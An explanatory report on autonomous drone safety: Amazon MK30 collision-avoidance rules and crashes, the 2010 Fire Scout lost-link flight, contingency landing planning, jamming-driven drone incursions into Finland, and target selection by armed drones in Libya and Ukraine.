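The first rule sends the drone left. Under the second, the plane is horizontal because both aircraft are flying level, so the drone has to go up or down. The helicopter is at the same height, so there is no reason to prefer either direction, and the software chooses down by default.

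If the helicopter is really flying at 44 metres per second, it will be 20 metres to the left when the drone reaches its path, so moving left takes the drone towards it. The table gives the closest distance in each case, assuming the drone has moved the full 30 metres in time.

| Helicopter's true speed | No manoeuvre | First rule: 30 m left | Second rule: 30 m down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m/s, as estimated | 12 m | 30 m | 32 m |
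| 44 m/s | 11 m | 6 m | 32 m |

With an accurate estimate, the two rules do about equally well. With a 10% error in the speed, the first rule turns a near miss into what Amazon's simulation would count as a collision. The second still works because it depends on the helicopter's height rather than its position along its path, and the camera measures height well in this case. If the helicopter appears level with the drone, it is at the drone's height whether it is 400 or 600 metres away.

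The plane only approximates where the other aircraft might be. Callari and colleagues don't calculate the full spread of possible positions, and their argument applies to sensors that measure direction better than distance, whereas radar often does the reverse. The result in the example would also change if the helicopter began to descend after the drone had committed to descending.

### Ten thousand simulated encounters

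Callari and colleagues tested the rules in 10,000 pairs of simulated encounters. In each pair, the other aircraft flew the same path twice, once while the drone stayed on its route and once while it used the rule being tested. The simulation used an exact model of the MK30's flight controller and reproduced the detection rates and position errors of its real sensors. Statistical models of real traffic generated the paths of helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and ultralights. The team built its own model to generate the paths of hot-air balloons.

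Without a manoeuvre, 980 collisions occurred. The first rule reduced that number to 81 (a risk ratio of 8.27%) and the second to 34 (3.47%).

| Other aircraft | Collisions with no manoeuvre | First rule (risk ratio) | Caused by first rule | Second rule (risk ratio) | Caused by second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 (0.18%) | 0 | 1 (0.18%) | 0 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 38 (16.24%) | 22 | 16 (6.84%) | 5 |
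| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 (18.64%) | 9 | 12 (10.17%) | 1 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 20 (32.26%) | 17 | 5 (8.06%) | 3 |
| All | 980 | 81 (8.27%) | 48 | 34 (3.47%) | 9 |

Under the first rule, the manoeuvre itself caused 48 of the 81 collisions. In those encounters, the drone would have missed the other aircraft if it had done nothing. For ultralights, the manoeuvre caused 17 of 20 collisions. The second rule caused 9 collisions but prevented 955. An avoidance system with imperfect information will probably always cause some collisions, so regulators should ask how many it causes as well as asking for the risk ratio.

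Balloons lower the overall ratios. They account for more than half of the collisions that occur when the drone doesn't manoeuvre, and both rules avoid them almost perfectly, presumably because they move slowly. Without balloons, the ratio rises to about 19% for the first rule and 8% for the second. Callari and colleagues counted every encounter equally and didn't adjust for how common each type of aircraft is, so 3.47% isn't an estimate of the risk in any particular place. They rightly recommend using the figures for each type. For a company delivering near an airfield used by light aeroplanes, the 10% figure is more relevant, though it is based on only 12 collisions and could plausibly be as high as 16%.

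These ratios also can't be compared with the TCAS ratio, which is based on a far larger zone. For all aircraft except balloons, Amazon counts a collision only when the aircraft comes within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically of the drone.

The second rule loses its advantage when the drone has less room above and below. When the team reduced the vertical room from 30 metres to 15 and kept 30 metres at the sides, the risk ratio was 8.8% for the first rule and 12.7% for the second. The second rule usually sends the drone up or down, so in most encounters the drone had half as much room to move. Real drones will often have this problem. At 350 feet, a drone can climb only about 15 metres before it reaches the usual 400-foot limit, and at 100 feet it would hit the ground if it descended 30 metres. Callari and colleagues suggest that a better rule would account for how far the drone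 can move in each direction, but they leave this for future work.

The simulated aircraft never react to the drone. This is realistic for balloons. In 2018 a drone and a balloon collided in Idaho, and the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the balloon's pilot had no opportunity to avoid the drone. A helicopter pilot can react, which may help or make things worse. If the pilot spots the drone and dives while the drone is also descending, no system coordinates their maneuvers the way TCAS does for two airliners.

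These results come from Amazon's own simulation of its own drone, and the details of the sensor model are not public. Callari and colleagues report no flight tests and don't state whether the drones in service use either rule. A remote supervisor wouldn't be a realistic alternative, because the encounters lasted less than 20 seconds from first detection to closest approach.

### The crashes in testing

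None of the MK30's documented accidents involved a crewed aircraft. Several involved height or obstacles, which the simulation left out.

On 16 December 2024, two MK30s crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes both crashes. The first drone had dropped its package and was returning to its landing pad. At 217 feet above the ground, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet.

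The drones estimated their height with lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Faulty readings led the software to conclude that the drones had landed, so it switched off the motors, as it should for a drone on the ground. The NTSB attributed one of the crashes to an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update, according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the finding.

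Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as finding no rain in the area that day. Either way, the software acted on a false height without adequately checking it against other data.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had such a check, using two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the software was designed to confirm a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. If so, the lidar alone could not have confirmed a landing at 217 feet, where neither switch would have been pushed in. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have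 prevented an accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

Amazon suspended commercial deliveries in January 2025. The FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon said that the drone now used several sensor inputs, so one bad lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but it declined to explain how they worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether rain or dust could distort several inputs at once. Amazon had found that dust could interfere with height readings at its site near Phoenix.

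A supervisor could not have saved the first drone, because an object dropped from 217 feet hits the ground in less than four seconds. The second drone flew for four minutes after the first crash, but it's unclear what a supervisor should have told it to do. Holding position would have used up the battery, and an ordinary landing command would have relied on the same faulty height reading. People could have done more before take-off by trying the new software on one drone at a time.

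In a test on 21 February 2025, Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. After coming to a stop on the ground, it rose again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the MK30's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

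The test involved the MK30's emergency landing procedure, not the sideways or vertical dodge in the simulation, but it illustrates a danger of descending by default. The simulation assumes the tube around the route is free of obstacles, so the drone can leave the plane of danger downwards without hitting anything. Close to the ground, the software has to account for both the aircraft above and the cart below. A supervisor had the best chance to limit the damage while the drone was lying beside the cart, when cutting the power might have kept it there.

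### Two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt, though a battery caught fire on the ground. The NTSB's factual accounts, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, allow a fairly exact timeline:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
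| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone climbs and departs |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone climbs and departs |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it, about 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up after the morning scan and had been standing for almost two hours when the first drone reached it. The drones were supposed to fly about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane extended to 197.3 feet. Even if both figures were exact, a drone would have cleared the top by less than three feet. The operator estimated that the drones hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet, so either that estimate was wrong or the drones were flying lower than planned.

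The published accounts leave out what the drones' sensors detected. The first drone was still at about 200 feet when its data stopped, with no sign of a dodge. The second dropped from about 200 feet to 60 in its last four seconds, according to NTSB Reports. That drop might have been an attempt to avoid the crane, but the drone was flying east and its track ended beyond the crane, so it may have been falling after the impact. By August 2026 the NTSB had not given a probable cause.

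The morning was calm and clear, so poor visibility wasn't to blame. Amazon suspended deliveries for two days and conducted its own review. After the review, a spokesperson was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology, Niles reports in *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The company still added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes.

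This explanation is hard to accept as it stands. If the drones were supposed to detect a crane while cruising, they failed twice. If they weren't, the rooftop scans were the main protection, and two scans a day are too few to reliably catch a crane that takes half an hour to erect. FLYING reports that the MK30 is designed to make an emergency landing if it encounters an unexpected obstacle, which suggests that Amazon expected the drones to detect some obstacles themselves. More inspections will help, but some risk will always remain because a crane could go up between the last inspection and the flight.

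The avoidance rules that Amazon's engineers described in 2026 wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Callari and colleagues mention that the software may misidentify the top of a mobile phone mast as an aircraft hovering almost still. If the drone's predicted path comes within a metre of such an object, it steers sideways, which is sensible. But if the predicted path has the top of the mast passing three metres to the right at the drone's own height, the second rule sends the drone down. Descending would take it away from a balloon, but a mast reaches the ground, so the drone would descend beside it, still three metres away.

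AOPA, the private pilots' association, cited the crashes in its comments on Part 108, arguing that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem. This is a fair point about fleets in general, because drones with the same software and the same outdated information are likely to make the same mistake. Two human pilots might have looked out at different moments or chosen different heights.

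This is also the accident in which a supervisor could have helped most. A supervisor watching a map that didn't show the crane could not have warned the first drone. But that drone's data stopped seven minutes and 22 seconds before the second drone departed, and a supervisor who noticed could have stopped further departures without knowing about the crane. Software could do the same with a rule that closes a route after an unexplained loss. The NTSB's accounts don't establish whether anyone at Amazon received an alert in those seven minutes, or whether that person had the authority to stop the next flight.

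An MK30 hit another obstacle, an internet cable, on 18 November 2025 while climbing away from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas. The collision damaged its propellers, but the emergency landing procedure worked. The FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB considered the event too minor to investigate, so there may never be a public account of whether the drone detected the cable. A supervisor would have had almost no time to intervene during the climb, but someone checking the yard beforehand could have marked the cable or refused the delivery.

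A check by a person can also fail. NTSB Reports (2026) records that in March 2026 another company's drone, the Pelican Cargo, hit a tree while descending. The planning software treated the trees as 46 feet high, but one was about 15 feet taller than those around it, and the people preparing the flight had missed it. The NTSB named the wrong height as the probable cause. It added that lidar or a similar sensor, which the drone didn't have, could have detected the tree and aborted the landing without waiting for a person.

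## Losing contact with the operator: the Fire Scout flight of 2010

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter 24 feet long, flew for about 20 minutes with nobody in control because its radio link had failed. It was on a test flight from Patuxent River in southern Maryland. Its software should have taken it straight back to the airfield, but it flew towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital.

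Drones often end up without a human operator because of a fault rather than by design. The software then can't get instructions, so people have to decide before take-off what it will do.

### What happened over Maryland

Captain Tim Dunigan, the Navy's programme manager, gave the fullest account in a statement. Grams Luftfartsblogg's *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010) includes it in a copy of a report by the Experimental Aircraft Association. The drone was 1,700 feet above the ground and 75 minutes into its flight when the operators lost contact. It flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-northwest and came within about 40 miles of Washington.

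Other accounts differ on the details. Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) gives an altitude of about 2,000 feet and a duration of more than half an hour, and ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30 minutes. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* gave the figure of 20 minutes. If the drone covered 23 miles in that time, it averaged 60 knots. At that speed, it would have reached the capital in another 35 minutes.

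The drone's transponder signalled to air traffic controllers that it had lost its link, and no other aircraft had to change course. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded North American air defence, later told reporters that his staff could have let the drone run out of fuel and hoped it crashed in a field, or shot it down, preferably away from towns. DefenceTalk's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports that the command was about to send up F-16 fighters when the operators regained control, though Winnefeld said it was "not close" to shooting.

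The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, then commanded the drone to land at Webster Field, near Patuxent River. Since a different station could reach it, the drone's radio was probably working, and the fault may have been on the ground.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the drone's failure to return. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws on reporting by Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently reached the drone just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, which the drone then abandoned. The Navy's statements don't confirm this account. If it is right, testers could have cut the link many times without finding the fault, because it appeared only when a command arrived at that moment.

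The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts during the investigation. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy also restricted how they could operate and developed a software change. It expected to resume flights in early September.

The loss of the link was foreseeable. The Pentagon's test office had already called the drone's main control link "not reliable" in *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*, part of its report for the 2009 financial year. The ground station's software could also break the link. An operator who deleted a target from a list during a flight would lose contact with the drone, according to a Pentagon report from June 2011 that CDR Salamander quotes in *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report*.

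Rear Admiral William Shannon objected to part of that report, rejecting the idea that a five-minute dropout in a five-hour flight made the mission a failure (Breaking Defense, 2011). His objection is reasonable, provided the drone does something safe in those five minutes. At 60 knots, a drone that doesn't follow its lost-link routine flies five nautical miles in that time.

### Detecting the loss, waiting and choosing

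Lost-link software usually starts with a timer that resets whenever a valid message arrives from the ground. Radio links often miss messages, such as when the aircraft banks and its body blocks the antenna, so the software declares a lost link only after a set period of silence. It may then wait longer in case the link comes back. A NASA study of existing procedures, by Fern and colleagues, includes one in which the drone turns back a minute after losing the link. Waiting longer avoids needless diversions but lets the drone fly further with nobody in control.

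After the wait, the drone can continue along its route, hold (circle or hover), return to base, or land. Designers and operators normally make this choice in advance. A flight plan for the military drone Shadow, published by the digital rights group EFF, sends the drone to a "holding and ditch point" to wait for the link to return. Operators have to choose such a point carefully because the drone may also come down there.

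Each of these choices can take a drone into forbidden airspace. Suppose a survey drone flies 6 kilometres east from its base and then turns north to go around a prohibited area. The area is a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres, centred 3 kilometres east and 5 kilometres north of the base. An airport's airspace begins 9 kilometres north of the base, and the operator expects to get permission to enter it before the drone arrives.

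The link fails when the drone is 7.4 kilometres north of the base, flying at 30 metres per second and 300 feet above the ground. The software waits 20 seconds, and in that time the drone reaches the 8-kilometre mark, above a power station with a no-fly zone from the ground to 200 feet.

| Fixed choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue | The drone enters the airport's airspace 33 seconds later without permission |
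| Hold | The drone is still there at 3 pm, when a temporary restriction takes effect |
| Return in a straight line | The drone spends about two minutes inside the prohibited circle |
| Land at once | The drone descends into the no-fly zone around the power station |

A longer wait would also have caused trouble. After a full minute, the drone would already have been 200 metres inside the airport's airspace.

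Retracing the outward route would keep the drone out of the circle, and two of the procedures in the NASA study did this. Here the drone would fly 14 kilometres home instead of 10, so it would need a larger battery reserve, and it may meet other drones coming the opposite way. A geofence filter like Guardrails could also keep the drone outside the circle, but it wouldn't plan a route home.

The operator's best remedy is to set a different response for each part of the route. That takes more work, and it can't allow for a restriction that the FAA adds after the link has failed.

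### A planner that works out a route during the flight

Software can instead plan a route when the emergency happens. In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) developed such a planner and tested it in simulation over Washington on a Cessna 182, a light aeroplane, with a failed engine. A drone that has lost only its link has more options because it can still climb, but its software would have to make the same trade-off between reaching a landing site, avoiding busy airspace and keeping away from people below.

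The planner first scores the airports within reach. It gives the largest weight, 0.5, to the slope between the aircraft and the start of the final approach, because an aircraft with height to spare can take a detour. It gives smaller weights to a headwind, a large runway, and the absence of commercial or military traffic.

To map the busy airspace, Tekaslan and Atkins divided the region into 9,000 cells and counted the aircraft tracks through each one. They used ADS-B records from 29 January 2025, the day a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport. Because such records miss some low-flying aircraft, they added helicopter corridors and no-fly zones from aviation charts. Each second of flight then has a cost:

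cost = 0.5 × traffic + 0.25 × closeness to a helicopter corridor + 0.25 × closeness to a no-fly zone

Each of the three inputs runs from 0 to 1. Adding up the cost over the whole flight gives the exposure in seconds, so ten seconds at a cost of 0.5 count as five. A no-fly zone only adds to the cost, so the planner can cross one if every other route has a higher total. With these weights, a second in the densest traffic adds twice as much to the total as a second in a no-fly zone. That priority is reasonable in an emergency, but people chose it well in advance, when they set the weights.

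The search starts from the aircraft's current position, height and course, and branches into the turns and straight glides it could make next. At every step, the search extends the branch with the lowest total, which is the exposure so far plus an estimate for the rest of the flight. The estimate accounts for the remaining distance, the glide angle, alignment with the runway, the population below and the traffic in a cone ahead of the aircraft. Some of these terms can be too high, so the planner may miss the best route. A version without that flaw found optimal routes but took minutes, too long for an aircraft without an engine.

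Tekaslan and Atkins compared the planner with a simpler method that uses Dubins paths, which are made of straight lines and turns. They ran 1,000 simulated emergencies, all within reach of at least one landing site. When only airspace counted, both methods produced a route in 975 cases. The planner's route had clearly less exposure in 621 of them and the simpler route in 95, with little difference in the other 259. Average exposure fell from 8.1 seconds with the simpler method to 3.9 with the planner.

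The planner was weaker on speed. Its target was three seconds, about the time it takes to steady a Cessna after its engine fails. Among flights to the best-scoring airport where the two methods clearly differed, the planner found the better route within that time in 62% of cases. This fell to 36% when the risk to people on the ground was included. The simpler method always took well under a second.

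Reducing one kind of risk can also increase the other. In one emergency near Joint Base Andrews, a military airfield, the planner's route cut airspace exposure from 5.6 seconds on the simpler route to 0.3, but it raised the ground risk from 27.6 to 148 because it passed over populated areas. Under the paper's formula for combined risk, the planner's route scores about 14 and the simpler one about 8, so the planner made the wrong choice. Tekaslan and Atkins suggest that an autonomous aircraft should compute both routes and fly the one with less risk, which would have avoided this error.

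The tests used traffic from a single day and a steady, known wind. The planner could not have helped the Fire Scout, which already had a suitable response but failed to carry it out. The planner also requires the aircraft's position, which jamming can make unavailable.

### Four armed drones in Finland

On 29 March 2026, two Ukrainian military drones crashed in south-eastern Finland. Finnish authorities found a third on 31 March and a fourth on 11 April, according to Kommersant's *Прокуратура Финляндии закрыла дело о падении четырех дронов* (2026). Ukraine had been attacking the nearby Russian oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. All four drones carried explosives, but nobody was hurt. LB.ua's *Фінляндія закрила справу щодо чотирьох українських дронів* (2026) reports that one blew up in the air and the authorities destroyed the others in controlled explosions.

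Finnish police and border guards published their conclusions in September. They had examined the drones, analysed observation data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia confirma que los drones caídos en primavera fueron desviados electrónicamente* (2026). They found that strong jamming of satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. Finland had not been the target. The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* reports that the prosecutor closed the case.

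Unlike the Fire Scout, which lost contact with its operators, these drones lost track of their own position. A drone that doesn't know where it is can't reliably fly home or circle a chosen point. It can keep its heading, but it can't correct for wind it doesn't measure. In a steady crosswind of 10 metres per second, it would be 36 kilometres off course after an hour. The error grows with distance, and some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026).

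Russia's intentions are less clear. A Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), accused Russia of deliberately redirecting the drones. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), from the Finnish communications agency Traficom, traces the interference to Russian territory but describes it as jamming that Russia uses to protect its own critical sites. The police finding fits the Finnish explanation somewhat better. Jamming only blocks the satellite signal, whereas steering a drone to a chosen place would normally require spoofing, which means sending it false positions.

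The Finnish military faced much the same choice that Winnefeld had faced in 2010. A pilot held fire on one drone to avoid collateral damage, and it came down north of the town of Kouvola, according to *Finland reports territorial violation by drones, at least one from Ukraine* (Kauranen and Solsvik, 2026). Holding fire spared people below from falling wreckage, but it let a drone with a live warhead come down wherever its flight ended. In May, a Romanian fighter on NATO duty shot down a drone over Estonia. Finland complained about the interference to Russia and to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for radio. In July it closed a section of airspace near the border and restricted shipping there, according to ArcticToday's *Finland closes airspace, restricts maritime traffic near Russia over drone risk* (2026).

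The incursions continued, and by December Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace on 12 days, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). The country's defence minister listed route-setting mistakes among the possible causes, so jamming may not explain every case.

Ukrainian planners can't switch off Russia's jammers, but they choose how close a route runs to a neighbour's border and what the drone does when its position estimate becomes unreliable. They could, for example, have it turn away from the border or come down in the sea. A drone that navigates by camera would depend less on satellites. A camera can also pick out a target, which is one reason armies facing heavy jamming want drones that attack without a link to an operator.

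## Attacking without a radio link: armed drones in Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring Libya's civil war for the UN Security Council described a drone that could find and attack a target with no link to its operator. News reports soon went further than the panel, suggesting that a machine had hunted people by itself for the first time. Better evidence has since come from Ukraine, where both armies have drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link, usually against a target that a person has picked.

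### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait over an area before it attacks. In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander.

Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's relevant paragraphs for law students. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

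The "or" leaves open the possibility that a larger, remotely piloted drone carried out any given attack. "Without requiring" describes what the Kargu-2 could do if its link failed, but doesn't establish that a link ever failed or that anyone had switched on the autonomous mode. These paragraphs also don't identify anyone hit by a Kargu-2.

The panel did mention "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but these were most likely missile launchers. The phrase comes right after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, and the sentence goes on to discuss how their crews used the sensors. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took the casualties to be Haftar's fighters.

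Specialists disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism, thought the panel had heavily implied that AI picked targets in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way, but that no outsider knew whether it had. He also pointed out that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to trace any death to one weapon.

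Some headlines went further than either of them. In its headline, Aviation Week attributed to the UN an unqualified claim that Turkish drones had attacked in autonomous mode. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* kept the "may" but added deaths and "no human input". Axios gave its 2021 article an equally dramatic title, *The age of killer robots may have already begun*, but acknowledged in the text that it wasn't clear whether any soldiers had died.

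STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously. He said an operator must press a button and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times, citing Nikkei Asia. A Turkish official, Ismail Demir, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey's armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

Neither reply fully answers the panel's claim. An operator can cancel an attack only while the link works, and the panel was describing drones that didn't need a link. Demir spoke about Turkish forces, but the panel attributed the offensive to Libyan forces. A record of the commands sent to each drone might show whether an operator was controlling it. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same with or without an operator in control, so watching the drone would not settle the question.

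### Why jamming moves the last part of the flight on board

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video, so the drone needs one radio channel for the picture and another for commands. A jammer floods those frequencies with noise. Jamming is strongest near the jammer, which often stands beside what it protects, such as a command bunker or a tank. Hills also block the signal as the drone descends, so the pilot is most likely to lose the link just before the drone reaches its target.

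Developers let an attack drone's software finish the flight if the radio link is lost. If the drone instead held its position, landed or returned home, as a delivery drone can, it would fail every time it was jammed.

*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes an attack that a reporter watched at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from reaching a warehouse where a Ukrainian crew believed an enemy drone team was hiding. On the third attempt, the crew used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot and navigator checked the picture against a map, agreed on the building and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down but kept going and hit the wall. It was unclear whether it harmed anyone.

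A drone can also lose its link without being jammed. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the Hornet, a longer-range attack drone that communicates by satellite and can lose the connection when it dives steeply. The satellite company can also restrict the service. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites a report that three days into new speed restrictions in November, every Ukrainian mission using the affected service had failed.

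Alternatively, a drone can trail a fibre-optic cable that keeps the pilot in control until impact. Both armies turned to cables in 2024 and early 2025 because the guidance software wasn't ready, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Cables are simple and immune to radio jamming, but they limit how far a drone can fly.

Software that only handles the final dive also can't help a drone that loses its link before the target is in view. According to the institute, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected from launch. A drone crossing a wide belt of jamming has to navigate alone and then find something to attack on the other side. Heavier jamming therefore encourages armies to let software choose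 the target as well as steer the drone.

In December 2026, Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov described two jamming zones over Kyiv that stop Russia's Shahed drones when they depend on satellite navigation or radio. Autonomous Shaheds still get through, according to *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

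### Who chooses the target

People use "AI drone" for machines that leave very different decisions to a person.

| What the drone does | What a person chooses | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a chosen target | The particular vehicle or building | How to steer towards it |
| Searches an area | The area and the class of target, such as radars or tanks | Which object to attack, and when |
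| Coordinates with other drones | The group's task, and perhaps its targets | Which drone attacks what, and in what order |

A drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds is an autonomous weapon system as the term is used here, but one that follows a target selected by a person is not. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons makes a similar distinction. Drones of either kind can coordinate. For example, six drones might divide up six trucks that an operator has marked or that the drones have found themselves.

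Weapons that search for their own targets long predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours, listening for air defence radars, and dives on any it detects. A powerful radar signal is a fairly reliable sign of a military target. Kallenborn worries about weapons that identify targets by camera. He told The Verge that a child in the street isn't carrying a radar, but image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier.

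Even when a person picks the target, the choice can be out of date by the time the drone arrives. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics says early versions of its guidance module could take control of a drone 400 metres from the target, and the summer 2025 version could do so at 2,000 metres, according to The New York Times. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 400 metres in 16 seconds and 2,000 metres in 80 seconds. In 80 seconds, an ambulance could pull up beside a targeted vehicle, or the vehicle's crew could climb out with their hands raised.

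If the link holds, the pilot can still intervene. In a demonstration for the newspaper, the test pilot let the software chase a car and took back control just before each impact. He was on the loop because he could still intervene. If a jammer had cut the link halfway down, he would have been out of the loop, even with the same drone and software.

### Drones that follow a chosen target

This kind is the most widespread, and it has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think tank study based on dozens of interviews. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

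Ukraine probably fell well short of that. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. By the end of the year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to units at the front, enough to equip about 2.5% of the drones Ukraine built in 2024. Other companies were selling modules too, but The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

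The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* claims that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026, and that units were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to hit enemy targets. It doesn't give the starting number of strikes or their share of the total. Even after a tenfold rise, that share could be small in a year when, according to Kryzhanivska, Ukraine set aside money for 9 million drones.

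RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, describes drones such as the Hornet that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on targets semi-autonomously. Outside analysts assessed that drones with this range carried out 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The weapons were therefore in regular use, but the count does not show how many of the strikes relied on onboard guidance.

The most quoted hit rates come from the CSIS interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the interviewees, autonomous navigation raised the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. Success could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims direct hits in over 70% of cases, according to DroneXL (2026). Neither figure comes from an independent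 trial.

The hit rate also depends on whether the count includes drones lost before their final approach. Only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets at well-defended sites, according to research by the British institute RUSI cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. That figure isn't specific to AI guidance. But if a drone had a 10% chance of reaching its final approach and a 75% chance of then completing it, it would hit 7.5% of the time.

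Sources also disagree about the distance at which software can recognise targets. CSIS puts it at about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. Differences in cameras and targets may explain part of the disagreement, as may exaggeration by sellers.

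The Ukrainian ministry's test in 2026 is the nearest thing to a common standard. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven companies passed. A drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, so a pass doesn't establish a hit rate of 70%. The ministry also wanted to buy these systems quickly, and it doesn't mention in its account whether anyone jammed the drones or hid the vehicle.

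Hitting a target is harder in combat than on a test field. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Technicians in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, the unit that attacked the warehouse, told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those flown by a skilled pilot. Both this and the CSIS figures can be true if the usual alternative to AI guidance is an average pilot whose signal keeps failing.

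### Drones that search, and drones that coordinate

There is less evidence of drones that pick their own targets. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that it had trained software to find a stationary object, such as an oil storage tank, and hit it with no pilot at the controls. An oil tank is one of the easier cases because it doesn't move, surrender or resemble a person. The newspaper knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission.

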